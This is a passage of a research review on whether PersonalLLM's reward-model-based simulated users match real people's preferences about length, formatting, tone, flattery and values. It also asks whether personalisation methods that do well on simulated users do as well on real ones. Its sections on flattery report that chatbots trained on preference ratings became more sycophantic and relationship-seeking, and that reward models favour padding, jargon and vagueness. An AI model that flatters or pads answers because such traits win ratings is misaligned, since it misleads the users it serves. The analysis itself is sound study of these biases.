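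Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, used Chatbot Arena votes to estimate how voters' tastes for length are distributed. The average coefficient was 0.39 and the standard deviation 0.30, so only about 9% of voters prefer shorter answers, other things being equal. A simulated population with the same standard deviation but an average of zero would vary just as much, yet half of its users would prefer shorter answers. PersonalLLM's users may differ from people in this way if they really have no common lean towards length.

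The regression's design makes it hard to tell whether reward models share people's preferences for length and formatting. Longer responses usually also contain more distinct words, common words and punctuation, so a user's preference for length could be spread across several coefficients, leaving the one for tokens close to zero. Each regression also considers responses individually rather than in pairs. Suppose a user always prefers the longer answer, choosing 60 tokens over 40 for a factual question and 450 over 400 for a poem. The rejected poem is far longer than the chosen factual answer, so length alone barely separates chosen from rejected responses, even though it determined both choices.

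The eight responses were also meant to be similar in length, and none could exceed 512 tokens, so the users rarely had to choose between a brief answer and a very long one. Because most of the 1,000 users closely follow one of ten base models, the spread of their coefficients mainly reflects differences between those ten models.

### How strongly people favour longer answers

In PRISM-X, each additional 100 characters in a chatbot's first response was associated with 1.57 times the odds of being chosen. Kirk and colleagues focused on first responses because, later in a conversation, liking a chatbot could lead people to draw more text out of it. Over whole conversations, the odds of being ranked first were only 1.15 times as high for each additional 100 characters. The persona-prompted GPT-4o twins favoured longer conversations about as much as people did.

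The average length of first responses ranged from 262 characters for the chatbot given a written description of the participant to 355 for the two trained on PRISM ratings. That gap is only about 15 words, but it corresponds to odds of about 1.5, or winning 60% of choices between two responses. When Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length, the chatbot trained to adapt to each participant kept a significant advantage over the ordinary one. The advantage of the chatbot trained on everyone's ratings shrank more, and the chatbot given a description no longer did significantly worse in people's choices and rankings. Much of the apparent effect of personalisation was therefore associated with length.

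The figure of 1.57 applies only to short answers. A hundred characters is about a third of a typical first response in PRISM-X, but roughly 3% of an 800-token answer, the average length in Fradkin and colleagues' data. If the odds kept multiplying by 1.57 for every hundred characters, a 500-token answer, which has about 400 more characters than a 400-token one, would beat it 86% of the time. The Arena votes imply only about 52%. Fradkin and colleagues measure length on a logarithmic scale, where doubling counts the same whether an answer starts at 50 tokens or 500. One standard deviation on this scale is roughly a threefold difference in length, and a voter with average tastes prefers an answer that much longer 60% of the time. PersonalLLM's responses can run to several hundred tokens, so the Arena estimate is more relevant to them than the 1.57 figure.

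### What style control measures

Chatbot Arena ranks chatbots with the Bradley-Terry model, so a chatbot can rise by writing longer answers as well as better ones. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), from the group that then ran the site, introduced an adjustment called style control. It adds the differences in style between the two answers to the usual formula:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_f \gamma_f z_f\Big), \qquad z_f = \text{standardised value of } \frac{f_A - f_B}{f_A + f_B}$$

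Each β is a chatbot's strength, and f is the number of tokens, list items, headers or bold passages in an answer. Dividing by the sum makes each difference relative to the answers' combined total, so 40 tokens against 20 counts for far more than 520 against 500. The fitted γ values show how strongly each feature is associated with winning. The adjusted ranking uses only the β values, as if every pair of answers had the same style. In that ranking, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini fell from joint sixth to eleventh, and xAI's Grok-2 mini fell from joint sixth to eighteenth.

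Two papers have since estimated these preferences from newer votes. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analysed about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, a French government site where visitors compare chatbots. In *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), ten AI agents each trained a chatbot, and visitors compared the chatbots in two rounds. The table converts the published estimates into the chance that an answer with one standard deviation more of a single feature beats an otherwise equal answer.

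| Votes | Length | List items | Headers | Bold text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, 2024 estimate | 56% | 51% | 51% | 50% |
| Chatbot Arena, votes from 2024 and 2025 | 60% | 50–51% | 50% | 51% |
| Compar:IA, July 2026 release | 52% | 50% | 52% | 53% |
| RSI Arena, first round | 54% | 57% | 50% | 56% |
| RSI Arena, second round | 60% | 56% | 53% | 50% |

A standard deviation represents a different amount of text in each row, so the figures are best compared within a row. Length has the largest effect in both sets of Chatbot Arena votes, bold text does by a small margin on the French site, and list items do in the first round of RSI Arena. That round has only 795 usable votes, and its estimate for length is compatible with no effect. The longer answer still won 72% of its decisive votes, because longer answers also tended to have more lists and bold text, and may have been better.

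Style features such as length and lists occur together so often that the estimated effect of each depends on which others are in the formula. In the French data, one standard deviation more list items was associated with 16.8% higher odds of winning when lists were the only style feature. That figure fell to 6.6% when Zilinskas and colleagues added other kinds of formatting. It fell to 1.7%, which is not statistically significant, when they also added length and measures of vocabulary and sentence structure. LMSYS's estimate for lists fell from 0.111 to 0.031 when length was added. A simulator that matches people's coefficient for lists in one version of the formula may therefore not match it in another, so a fair comparison has to use the same features and answers for the simulator and for people.

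Voters also disagree about formatting much more than the averages suggest. Fradkin and colleagues estimate that the average voter slightly prefers an answer with a table, which wins 54% of the time, but 42% of voters would rather not have one. About 46% dislike emoji, and the figures for bold text imply that around 41% would prefer less of it. A realistic simulated population would therefore mostly agree about length and split almost evenly over tables. PersonalLLM's regression cannot show whether its users do this, because list items are the only formatting among its seven measurements.

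The human estimates of disagreement are uncertain too, and the true differences between people could be smaller. Fradkin and colleagues treat every vote as coming from a different person, so someone who prefers a table in one vote and plain prose in another looks like two people with opposite tastes. Tastes also vary with the request. On some kinds of prompt, the win rate of an answer one standard deviation longer rises from 60% to 66%.

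### When only length or structure changes

Votes like these cannot fully separate length from quality. LMSYS notes, for example, that a step-by-step explanation can make an answer to a reasoning question both longer and better. Fradkin and colleagues go further than style control by having a language model score each answer's accuracy and holding that score fixed, but equally accurate answers can still differ in completeness.

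Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, instead created pairs of answers meant to differ in only one feature. For length, they had GPT-4o answer 100 one-sentence questions from Chatbot Arena, then told it to lengthen each answer without changing anything else, and then to shorten the longer version. The test compares these two rewrites and leaves out the original answer, so that any side effects of rewriting, such as a smoother style, are in both versions. The structure test used the same procedure, with instructions to make an answer more or less structured, for example by turning prose into a list.

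Four reward models scored every pair. All four were trained on the same preference dataset, and none is among PersonalLLM's ten. For each feature, Bharadwaj and colleagues recruited 300 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. Three people judged each pair, reading the question and both versions, then choosing one or declaring a tie. The majority's choice became the human label.

| Version preferred | Reward models | Majority of people |
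|---|---|---|
| Longer | 60.1% | 33.7% |
| More structured | 89.5% | about the same |

Reward models and people leaned in opposite directions on length, so the models must have disagreed with the human majority on at least 26% of pairs, and probably on many more. The models chose the structured version as often as people did overall, but still disagreed with the majority on roughly 13% to 15% of pairs. Choosing it equally often at random would have led to disagreement on about 19%, so the models were only slightly better than chance at identifying the pairs where people didn't prefer structure.

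The human labels for length are noisy. After Bharadwaj and colleagues removed ties and three-way splits, 89 pairs remained, and the published agreement rate implies that all three people chose the same version on only about 16% of them. A majority vote can also make a preference look stronger than it is. If each person independently chose the longer version 39% of the time, the majority would choose it about 34% of the time. The gap between reward models and a typical individual may therefore be nearer 20 points than 26. With 89 pairs, the human figure has a margin of error of about ten points, which still leaves it below 50%.

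People prefer longer answers in Arena but shorter ones here, most likely because longer answers in Arena usually contain more content, while most of the extra text in this test was padding. The rewriting may also have changed more than length. In the example that Bharadwaj and colleagues print, a plain sentence about exercise and "cardiovascular health" becomes a long one about "muscular fortification" and cortisol levels. Some people may have been rejecting the technical language, which another part of the study tests separately. Either way, a reward model that scored answers only by word count would match people's preferences fairly often in Arena but usually not here.

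Length was also one of the features on which language models that judge answers without playing a particular person differed most from people in this test. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) compares seven such judges with Chatbot Arena voters and finds that all seven differ significantly from the voters on text length, but not on lists or headers. These results don't contradict the close match that Kirk and colleagues found for their twins, because the twins judged conversations with much shorter responses.

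Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct the reward models with extra training. For length, they took 1,000 existing preference pairs, lengthened the rejected answer in each, and trained the models to keep rejecting it. The models' preference for longer versions fell from about 60% to about 45%, much closer to the human figure. Yet their disagreement with people on individual pairs fell by only 3.4 points, a change too small to distinguish from chance. The same kind of training for structure made matters slightly worse, because the models' preference had already matched people's and the training pushed it below theirs.

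### Why mixing cannot remove a shared bias

If every base model overvalues length, a weighted mixture will overvalue it too. Suppose each base model's score is the sum of a part that depends on content and a part that rises with length:

$$RM_b(x,y) = q_b(x,y) + \lambda_b\,\ell(y) \quad\Rightarrow\quad R_i(x,y) = \sum_b w_{i,b}\,q_b(x,y) + \Big(\sum_b w_{i,b}\lambda_b\Big)\ell(y)$$

Here ℓ is length and λ_b is the value base model b assigns to it. The user's value for length is the weighted average in the last bracket, so it always lies between the smallest and largest λ_b.

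Suppose three base models add 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 points for every extra 100 tokens. A user with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 on these models adds 0.41. The user who values length least has all the weight on the first model and still adds 0.2. If these users compare two versions of the answer about pizza in Naples that differ only by 100 tokens of padding, they all choose the padded one, whatever their weights. This population cannot include a real traveller who finds padding irritating and would take off 0.1 points for it.

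A chart of these users' length coefficients would still show a wide spread, from 0.2 to 0.8. Raising α would only move the users towards the middle of that range. Standardising the base models' scores wouldn't help, because it multiplies each λ_b by a positive number and so can't change its sign. Adding more base models would help only if at least one of them lacks the bias. A negative weight would work in principle, since weights of 2 and −1 on the first two models give 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, but it would also reverse everything else the second model rewards, including accuracy.

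It is uncertain whether PersonalLLM's ten models share such a bias. Zollo and colleagues' regression showed no uniform lean, which is some evidence against it, although correlated features and pooled prompts could have hidden one. The four models in the controlled test preferred padding on average, but they shared their training data, while PersonalLLM's ten come from several developers, so the result may not apply to them. Running the ten on the same controlled pairs would take little work because the human labels already exist.

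Fradkin and colleagues build simulated users without this restriction. Each user has a weight for each of thirteen text features, such as length, tables and bold passages, along with weights for accuracy and a few properties of the chatbot. They draw the weights from a distribution estimated from Arena votes, and the weights on text features can be negative, so some users dislike long answers, in about the proportion that the votes imply. But like the users that Barreto and colleagues built from measurements of the text, the simulated users have individual tastes only for features that someone has listed.

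### What length control takes away

An experimenter could also keep the reward models and correct the simulated users' scores. The usual approach, length-controlled scoring, estimates how much a score rises with length and subtracts that amount. This is reasonable if the whole rise is a mistake, but some people do want long answers.

The table shows how different corrections would affect a hypothetical simulated population that overvalues length. Its average length coefficient is 0.80, about twice that of Arena voters, and its standard deviation is the same as theirs, 0.30.

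| Population | Average length coefficient | Standard deviation | Prefer shorter answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena voters | 0.39 | 0.30 | 9% |
| Simulated users, uncorrected | 0.80 | 0.30 | under 1% |
| Each user's own length effect removed | 0 | 0 | none (all indifferent) |
| 0.80 subtracted for everyone | 0 | 0.30 | 50% |
| 0.41 subtracted for everyone | 0.39 | 0.30 | about 9% |

Removing each user's own length effect erases a real difference between people, so a personalisation method would get no credit for learning who wants detail and who wants a quick answer. Subtracting the average from everyone keeps the differences but creates an artificially large group who prefer brevity. Only the last correction reproduces the human distribution, but it relies on a figure of 0.41, which an experimenter cannot choose without human data. Even with that figure, the experimenter could not tell whether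 a particular person belongs to the 9%.

No single correction suits every comparison, either. The Arena votes imply a positive length coefficient, while people's dislike of padding in the controlled test implies a negative one. A formula that only counts tokens cannot fit both, because it cannot distinguish a useful extra paragraph from an empty one. The right adjustment also depends on the task. Huang and colleagues report that style control has been the default view of Arena's main leaderboard since May 2025. But according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, in August 2025 Arena stopped using style control by default for answers based on web searches, after noticing that style had different effects there.

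Rankings have the same problem. Style control estimates one coefficient per feature for all voters, so a chatbot that writes thorough answers loses credit for them even among people who want thoroughness. Adjusting for formatting alone moved Mistral Large from third to twenty-fourth place in the French data. Adjusting for length and language features as well moved 36 of the 116 chatbots by at least ten places. Zilinskas and colleagues compared the rankings with outside benchmarks and found no evidence that the adjusted ones measure ability better. They recommend publishing both the adjusted and unadjusted rankings. Reporting both results would also be sensible in experiments on simulated users, because a personalisation method that wins only before the adjustment may just have learned to write more.

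The adjustment can also leave some of the effect of length in the ratings. Between the two rounds of RSI Arena, the median answer from the chatbot trained by DeepSeek's agent grew from 61 tokens to 508. Its style-controlled rating, which is supposed to discount length, rose from 207 points below a reference chatbot to 35 points below it. The votes alone are not enough to tell whether the 61-token answers were too short to be useful and people rewarded the added content, or whether one coefficient could not account for such a large change in length.

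## Do reward models capture preferences about tone and values?

Reward models learn some of people's preferences about tone, but these are specific to the raters and setting. Reddit voters favour slang, while PRISM's participants penalise it. Reward models also have biases about values that nobody chose, some from the language model they are built on and some apparently from quirks of the training data. PersonalLLM's simulated users have plausible preferences about tone, but no one has compared these with the preferences of people judging the same responses.

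### PersonalLLM's users and tone

Zollo and colleagues studied tone with the same kind of regression they used for length and formatting. Automatic classifiers scored the responses for formality, educational value and five emotions (approval, caring, excitement, joy and optimism). The users tended to favour responses with educational value and dislike highly formal ones, although the strength of both preferences varied from user to user. The paper mentions no shared preference for any of the emotions.

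The preference for educational value could partly be a preference for length. A response that explains more usually gets a higher educational score and is also longer. The regression for tone did not control for length, so a user who chose responses only because they were longer could appear to value education.

The classifiers also measure something narrower than tone. The one for educational value comes from FineWeb-Edu, a project that selects web pages for training language models, and the one for emotions comes from GoEmotions, a collection of labelled Reddit comments. Neither was designed for chatbot answers. The classifiers also score the response without using the person's question. Suppose someone writes that her dog has died and asks what to do with his leftover medicine. An answer that opens with condolences would probably score high for caring. A plain answer that tells her which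 shelters accept unopened packets might score low, although she could find it kinder. Formality scores have the same problem, because a letter to a landlord should be more formal than a chat about films.

### What people reward in conversation

PRISM-X provides a human standard for some aspects of tone. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored the chatbots' side of each conversation from 1 to 10 on four traits: specificity (concrete, tailored content), sycophancy (flattery, excessive agreement and avoiding disagreement), relationship-seeking (acting like a friend, for example by claiming shared experiences) and opinionatedness (committing to clear positions). Kirk and colleagues then estimated how people's 0–100 ratings changed with each trait, holding length and the other three traits constant. They separately estimated how each trait changed the odds that a chatbot ranked first, both for people and for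 the persona-prompted GPT-4o twins that held their own conversations.

| Trait | People's rating, per step | Odds of ranking first, people | Odds of ranking first, twins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | +4.88 points | × 1.33 | about the same |
| Sycophancy | +2.25 points | × 1.18 | about the same |
| Relationship-seeking | +1.11 points | × 1.12 | × 0.96 |
| Opinionatedness | no effect | × 1.07 | about the same |

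One step of specificity is worth nearly as much as the 5.78-point gap between the individually trained chatbot and the ordinary one. The twins leaned the same way as people on three of the traits but had little preference either way about relationship-seeking, so an experiment that relied on them would underrate a chatbot people liked for its friendliness.

These estimates have two weaknesses. GPT-5.4 gave very similar scores when it repeated the task, but that doesn't show that people would call the same responses flattering. People who already liked a chatbot may also have prompted some of its flattery. In the human conversations, a more flattering message from the person predicted a more flattering reply from the chatbot at the next turn.

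Preference data can teach a model these tastes. The two chatbots trained on PRISM ratings scored higher than the other two on specificity (by 0.46), sycophancy (0.50) and relationship-seeking (0.63). Multiplying each difference by its effect on ratings and adding the results gives about 4 points of the roughly 7-point gap between the two pairs. Sycophancy and relationship-seeking account for nearly 2 of those 4 points. A reward model trained on the same ratings would probably learn to reward both traits, and so would a simulated user built from it. That user would match what people choose in the moment, but Kirk and colleagues warn that these traits could harm people over months or years.

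### Flattery, jargon and vagueness on their own

Bharadwaj and colleagues used controlled pairs of answers to separate flattery from the rest of a conversation. They generated 100 questions that express an opinion, such as whether modern art is just lazy compared with classical techniques, and GPT-4o wrote a more agreeable and a more neutral version of each answer. The majority of people preferred the agreeable version for about half of the questions, and the four reward models chose it slightly less often. Three language models that judged the answers without a persona chose it about 75% to 85% of the time. On average, the reward models were much closer to people than the language-model judges were.

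The reward models were less successful on individual pairs, disagreeing with the human majority on 40.6% of them, compared with 50% for coin flips. This was partly because the human labels were inconsistent. With ties and three-way splits removed, the published agreement rate implies that all three people chose the same version on about 22% of pairs, while three coin flips would match 25% of the time.

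People may therefore have had no firm preference about flattery, or they may have had opposing preferences, which a simulated population would need to include. With only three strangers judging each pair, we can't tell which. The strangers were also reading flattery aimed at someone else, whereas PRISM-X's participants were flattered themselves, which may be why flattery had a clearer benefit in that study.

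The gap was larger for jargon. The reward models chose the more technical version 47.5% of the time, compared with 20.9% for the human majority. If each person chose independently, a majority rate of 20.9% would correspond to about 30% for a typical individual, which would make the gap with individuals about 18 points rather than 27. The reward models disagreed with the majority on just over half the pairs, close to the 49% expected if both had chosen at random at those rates.

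After extra training like that for length, the models chose the technical version about 22% of the time, almost exactly as often as people did. Their disagreement with people fell to roughly a third of pairs. But random choices at these rates would also disagree on about a third, so there is little sign that the models had learned when people want technical language. A simulated population corrected in this way would dislike jargon as much as people do overall, but would still dislike it in the wrong answers.

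The models' tolerance of jargon probably came from their training data. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, when only one response contained jargon, that response was preferred 54.4% of the time. Technical terms in ordinary answers often accompany real expertise, but the controlled test added only the terms, turning "healthy blood pressure" into "hemodynamic homeostasis", and most people rejected the result. Across all five features, a feature's presence correlated at +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's.

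The reward models also chose the vaguer of two answers about 61% of the time, far more often than the human judges did. This evidence is weaker because the questions were about language-processing research and the judges were the researchers themselves, who considered a preference for vagueness a clear flaw from the start. But the PRISM-X estimates support their view, since participants rewarded specificity more than any other trait. Extra training lowered the reward models' preference for vagueness by about 30 points and their disagreement with the judges by about 23.

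### How raters' tastes depend on the setting

Human raters also disagree about tone, and much of the disagreement is between datasets. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) looked for features that raters reward, with no list set in advance. They represented each response as an embedding, a list of numbers that captures its meaning, and took the difference between the two embeddings in each preference pair. For each of seven datasets, they trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes each difference using about four of 32 learned features. GPT-5 named the features from examples. A regression then estimated how much each feature changes a response's chance of winning, holding length constant.

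On average, the features recovered about two-thirds of a trained reward model's advantage over guessing. In a dataset where raters had explained their choices, 60.4% of the explanations matched at least one feature active in the pair being compared, versus 33.3% for randomly selected inactive features.

The table shows some of the effects. HH-RLHF is Anthropic's collection of labelled conversations, and Community Alignment is a multilingual dataset with raters from five countries.

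| Raters | Feature of the response | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit | Informal language or slang | +7 points |
| PRISM | Neutral, formal tone | +9 points |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 points |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 points |
| Community Alignment | Optimistic, without criticism | +12 points |
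| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 points |

To compare the datasets directly, Movva and colleagues had a language model label the same features in 10,000 pairs from each. An informal, expressive tone helped a response in Chatbot Arena and hurt it in PRISM. Flippant jokes helped on Reddit and in Arena but hurt in HH-RLHF, and a critical stance helped on Reddit but hurt in Community Alignment. These reversals may reflect differences in what people were discussing rather than in the raters themselves. PRISM encouraged its participants to discuss subjects such as abortion and religion, and someone who enjoys jokes about lighter subjects may not want them there.

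A reward model learns such tastes from its training data. Movva and colleagues trained one on Arena votes and tested it on the safety questions in the RewardBench 2 benchmark. It was right 8.9% of the time, while random guessing would have scored 25%. They then reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs in which the feature for refusing was strongest and retrained the model. Its accuracy on safety rose to 46.2%, and its performance on other subjects stayed about the same.

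This makes it hard to judge whether the dislike of formality among PersonalLLM's simulated users reflects real people's preferences. Their dislike seems to fit Reddit and Arena better than PRISM. Yet most of PersonalLLM's prompts come from Anthropic's helpfulness conversations, and the HH-RLHF raters marked down informality and jokes. Both findings can be true, since a plain answer is neither highly formal nor jokey, but the simulated users' preference cannot count as a match with people in general.

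A simulated user built by mixing reward models from different settings doesn't adapt to the setting as a person does, because its weights stay the same whatever the topic. Suppose a base model trained on Reddit votes adds 0.3 points for a joke, and another trained on PRISM ratings subtracts 0.3. If the simulated user weights them equally, a joke never changes its score, while a real person might welcome a joke about films and resent one about a funeral.

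Individual raters differed more over layout than over tone, at least in the Community Alignment dataset. The dataset records who made each choice, so Movva and colleagues could estimate how much people's tastes varied. The most divisive feature was the use of paragraphs instead of bullet points, which most raters disliked but an estimated 18% preferred. The spread of tastes for this feature was 0.42, compared with 0.22 or less for every other feature, including those about tone and values.

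The researchers then used up to 16 of each person's conversations to fit that person's own weight for this one feature. This improved predictions of the person's remaining choices by up to 1.1 points on a scale where guessing scores 50 and perfect prediction scores 100. This is a rare case of fitting individual weights to real choices, although the weight was on a feature of the text, not a reward model's score.

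The sustainability result shows how easily a reward model could misrepresent people's values. Movva and colleagues examined the pairs and concluded that raters rejected sustainability advice because it was irrelevant to the question. Widespread dislike of environmentalism is an unlikely explanation, since about 75% of Community Alignment's raters described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. A reward model trained on these choices might penalise the same advice even when someone wanted it. A simulated user built from that model would then appear to oppose environmentalism, though the raters may not have.

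### Values in one-word answers

Raters can teach a reward model about a value only if the responses they compare differ in it. For example, if both responses in every pair reflect secular values, the labels contain no information about whether raters prefer traditional ones. The leanings of the underlying language model may then survive training. Christian and colleagues traced some leanings to the underlying model in a training experiment, and also measured such leanings in ten leading reward models that other developers released.

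The researchers used 54 versions of a question about the greatest or worst thing ever, and ranked words from dictionaries psychologists use to study values. One dictionary covers agency (words such as "success" and "skills") and communion (words such as "love" and "friends"). As in the training experiment, models built on Llama scored agency words higher for the positive questions, while those built on Gemma scored communion words higher. The pattern reversed for the negative questions, as it should if the scores reflect values.

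The differences were 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. If the rankings are normally distributed, this means a value drawn at random from the favoured family would rank above one from the other family about 61% of the time. On average, the ten highest-scoring words for the Gemma models included five about communion and none about agency, while those for the Llama models included 3.7 about communion and 2.3 about agency. Both families rewarded love and friendship, and the Llama models also rewarded freedom and opportunity.

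Results from a second dictionary, which covers moral concerns, were less clear. As answers to the positive questions, Llama models ranked words about authority and fairness higher than Gemma models did, while Gemma models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. But only care showed the expected reversal for the negative questions. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, the same family ranked the words higher whether the question asked for the best or the worst thing. That looks more like a bias toward certain words than a moral preference. The study compared reward models only with one another, so it cannot show which family is closer to human preferences.

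The earlier audit by Christian and colleagues did include people, through the website where visitors rank things and concepts. The largest differences between the visitors' rankings and the reward models' involved sex and social groups. Visitors ranked "Human sexual activity" 45th of about 7,500 items, while the reward models placed it 5,913th on average. The corresponding ranks for "Black people" were about 203rd and 6,591st. The visitors were not a representative sample, but differences this large are hard to attribute to sampling alone.

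The reward models may be penalising the mention of a group instead of judging the group itself. "Jews" was among the short answers that one model scored lowest, both for the question about the greatest thing and for the question about the worst thing. The researchers suggest that such words occur disproportionately in the unsafe or rejected examples used to teach reward models to avoid harm. Familiarity also seems to matter, because most of the models scored common words higher than rare ones, even for opposite questions.

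No one has shown how far these penalties affect full-length responses, or whether PersonalLLM's ten base models have them. In many comparisons they would make little difference, because a penalty that applies equally to every response cancels out. If someone asks about Jewish history, for example, all eight responses will mention Jews. A penalty could matter when only some responses mention a group, as when one list of recommended novels describes an author as Black and another does not. As with length, mixing the base models could not remove a penalty they all shared.

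### Six preferences compared

In this table, "ensembles" are PersonalLLM's weighted users. None of the comparisons has ensembles and people judging the same chatbot responses.

| Preference | What ensembles show | What people show | How direct the comparison is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | No common lean | Most favour longer answers in Arena, but most reject padding | Indirect: different responses, and overlapping measurements may hide a lean |
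| Formatting | No common lean on list items | Structure usually helps, but a minority prefers paragraphs | Indirect: different responses, and no measure of headers, tables or bold text for ensembles |
| Formality | A tendency to dislike high formality | Informality helps on Reddit and in Arena, and hurts in PRISM and HH-RLHF | Indirect: different responses and different definitions of formality |
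| Warmth | No shared preference reported for caring or joy | A small preference for relationship-seeking in PRISM-X | Very indirect: emotional wording compared with friendly behaviour |
| Flattery | No test | A preference for it in their own conversations, but an even split on answers to invented questions | None for ensembles; four single reward models were close to people on average, but not pair by pair |
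| Values | Survey answers about as close to the public's as equal shares would be | Opinions vary by group, and the values that raters reward vary by dataset | Same questions, but from a multiple-choice survey |

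## Do results obtained with simulated users hold for real users?

Simulated users have ranked methods much as people did when the methods differed a lot. There is less evidence on personalisation methods, which often differ by only a few points, and much of it is discouraging. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) tested three of these methods and a global reward model on PersonalLLM's reward-model users and on human raters. The same method came first with both groups, but the order of the other three changed.

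### How an imperfect simulator can rank methods correctly

A simulator can be wrong about people in ways that affect every method equally. Let h(M) be the share of real people's choices that method M predicts correctly, and s(M) the share of simulated users' choices. Suppose that

$$s(M) = a + b\,h(M) + e(M), \qquad b > 0$$

Here a is how much easier simulated users are to predict in general, b is how far the simulation stretches or shrinks the differences between methods, and e(M) is any advantage that M has only in simulation. The simulation puts M₁ above M₂ when

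$$b\,\big[h(M_1) - h(M_2)\big] > e(M_2) - e(M_1)$$

The general ease of prediction, a, cancels out of the comparison. If two methods predict 64% and 62% of real choices, and simulated users add 20 points to both, the better method still scores higher. But if the weaker method gains another 3 points because it makes the same assumptions as the simulator, it scores 85% and the better method scores 84%.

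Real users choose inconsistently, which shrinks the gaps between methods but doesn't necessarily change their ranking. Two methods that score 80% and 70% on simulated users who always follow their taste would score 68% and 62% on people who choose against their taste on a random fifth of pairs. A researcher would need about three times as many test choices to detect the smaller gap. The ranking could change if one method learns less well than the other from inconsistent histories.

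The best-known favourable result is still from AlpacaFarm, which in 2023 reported a 0.98 correlation between how simulated users (prompted language models) and people ranked training methods. Dubois and colleagues also list the two places where the rankings disagreed. People preferred a model fine-tuned on 10,000 examples to one fine-tuned on 52,000 (win rates of 44.3% and 40.7%), but the simulated users reversed the order (36.7% and 39.2%). People also narrowly preferred a small model trained with reinforcement learning to ChatGPT (55.1% and 52.9%), whereas the simulated users strongly preferred ChatGPT (46.8% and 61.4%).

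Dubois and colleagues don't consider either mismatch a major mistake, because they wouldn't expect the method people preferred to be much better than the other. But swapping two pairs of neighbours in a list of ten methods lowers the correlation only from 1 to 0.98, so a correlation that high is still weak evidence about methods that are close together. The PRISM-X result has the same limitation, since its GPT-4o twins recovered the average ranking of just four chatbots.

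### When a method shares the simulator's assumptions

Bose and colleagues' method, LoRe, learns a small set of reward functions and gives each person weights on them. The weights are never negative and add up to 1, so LoRe is built on the same assumptions about people as the formula that generated PersonalLLM's simulated users. Barreto and colleagues propose a nearly identical method that allows negative weights, and they point out that LoRe's restriction slightly limits the preferences it can represent. The restriction doesn't hurt LoRe on PersonalLLM, because every simulated user's weights satisfy it.

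The method that best predicts simulated users' choices could do worse than another method with real users. Suppose one method gives each person a fixed weight for caution, while a second finds similar questions in the person's history and imitates those choices. If simulated users want the same degree of caution on every topic, the first method might predict 95% of their choices and the second 80%. But if real people want caution about medicine and bluntness about films, and ask about each equally often, the first method would be right half the time, while the second might still be right 80% of the time. The first method could do better only if one of its reward functions happened to change with the topic as people's preferences do.

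Bose and colleagues' results allow a direct comparison between simulated and human data. They trained on 1,000 simulated users from PersonalLLM with 45 choices each, then adapted to 1,000 new users from nine choices each. Their human data came from 40 of TL;DR's raters and 1,286 PRISM participants with about four choices each. Half the raters and half the participants were new to the model.

The table shows accuracy averaged over familiar and new users. VPL converts a person's past choices into a list of numbers that adjusts the reward model. PAL gives each person an ideal point and scores responses by their distance from it.

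| Method | PersonalLLM, α = 0.001 | PersonalLLM, α = 0.01 | PersonalLLM, α = 0.1 | TL;DR, 100 choices per rater | TL;DR, 150 choices per rater | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRe | 93.8% | 94.1% | 96.0% | 65.6% | 66.5% | 71.0% |
| VPL | 86.5% | 89.0% | 92.4% | 62.9% | 63.1% | 61.4% |
| Global reward model | 86.4% | 87.5% | 93.2% | 60.0% | 63.7% | 62.5% |
| PAL | 85.7% | 86.6% | 91.7% | 64.5% | 64.1% | 64.9% |

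LoRe eliminated between 41% and 54% of the global model's errors on reward-model users, but only 8% to 14% on the real users in TL;DR. Its lead over the global model in points was similar, at 2.8 to 7.4 on reward-model users and 2.8 to 5.6 on TL;DR, because the global model made far fewer errors on reward-model users to begin with. Some of the remaining errors on TL;DR are probably unavoidable, because people are inconsistent.

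LoRe's lead on TL;DR also depended on the models having little data. Another 50 choices per rater improved the global model by 3.7 points and LoRe by only 0.9. The raters had about 2,000 training choices each on average, so a global model trained on all of them might have closed more of the gap.

PAL came last in all three simulated populations and second on both human datasets. Bose and colleagues attribute its weak results to the large number of users, since it did better with only 40 raters. PAL may also have been at a disadvantage because its ideal points fit users whose preferences are weighted sums less naturally than LoRe's weights do. On PRISM, however, PAL placed second only because of its results on people whose choices were in its training data. It predicted 59.0% of new participants' choices, compared with 61.0% for the global model.

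### Real PRISM choices

Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025) report in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* that the published code does not reproduce the most impressive human result in that table, LoRe's 71.0% on PRISM, because of errors in how the dataset was prepared. In their test, LoRe predicted 56.5% of new participants' choices, or 60.3% with a different training procedure, while a global reward model predicted 64.5%. Unlike Bose and colleagues, they started from a much smaller language model and did not use an existing reward model, so the tests are not equivalent. But the 8.5-point gain on PRISM should not count as evidence that LoRe works for real users.

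Rezk and colleagues trained seven versions of personalised reward models on the choices of 1,232 participants and adapted them to 139 new ones. In their main results, the global model was 77.9% accurate, while the personalised models ranged from 52.8% to 74.3%. These figures use one test choice per person, so each has a margin of error of at least seven points. On all the test choices, the global model was still the most accurate at 64.5%, compared with 49.1% to 62.7% for the personalised models.

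A second version of the global model, which averaged its scores over all the words in a response, reached 59.2%, and four of the personalised models scored higher. The design of the reward model mattered at least as much as whether it was personalised.

One of the seven methods, PReF, beat a global reward model on simulated choices, but an adapted version did not on real ones. The paper that introduced PReF, *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, used simulated PRISM participants. Rezk and colleagues found from the code that GPT-4o mini had played the participants and that exactly 50 of them had judged each of 1,809 pairs of responses. With fewer than ten answers from each new simulated user, PReF led the global model by 10 to 15 points on a measure of how well its scores separated preferred responses from rejected ones. On the real participants' choices, Rezk and colleagues'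 adaptation of PReF scored 62.7%, slightly below the global model.

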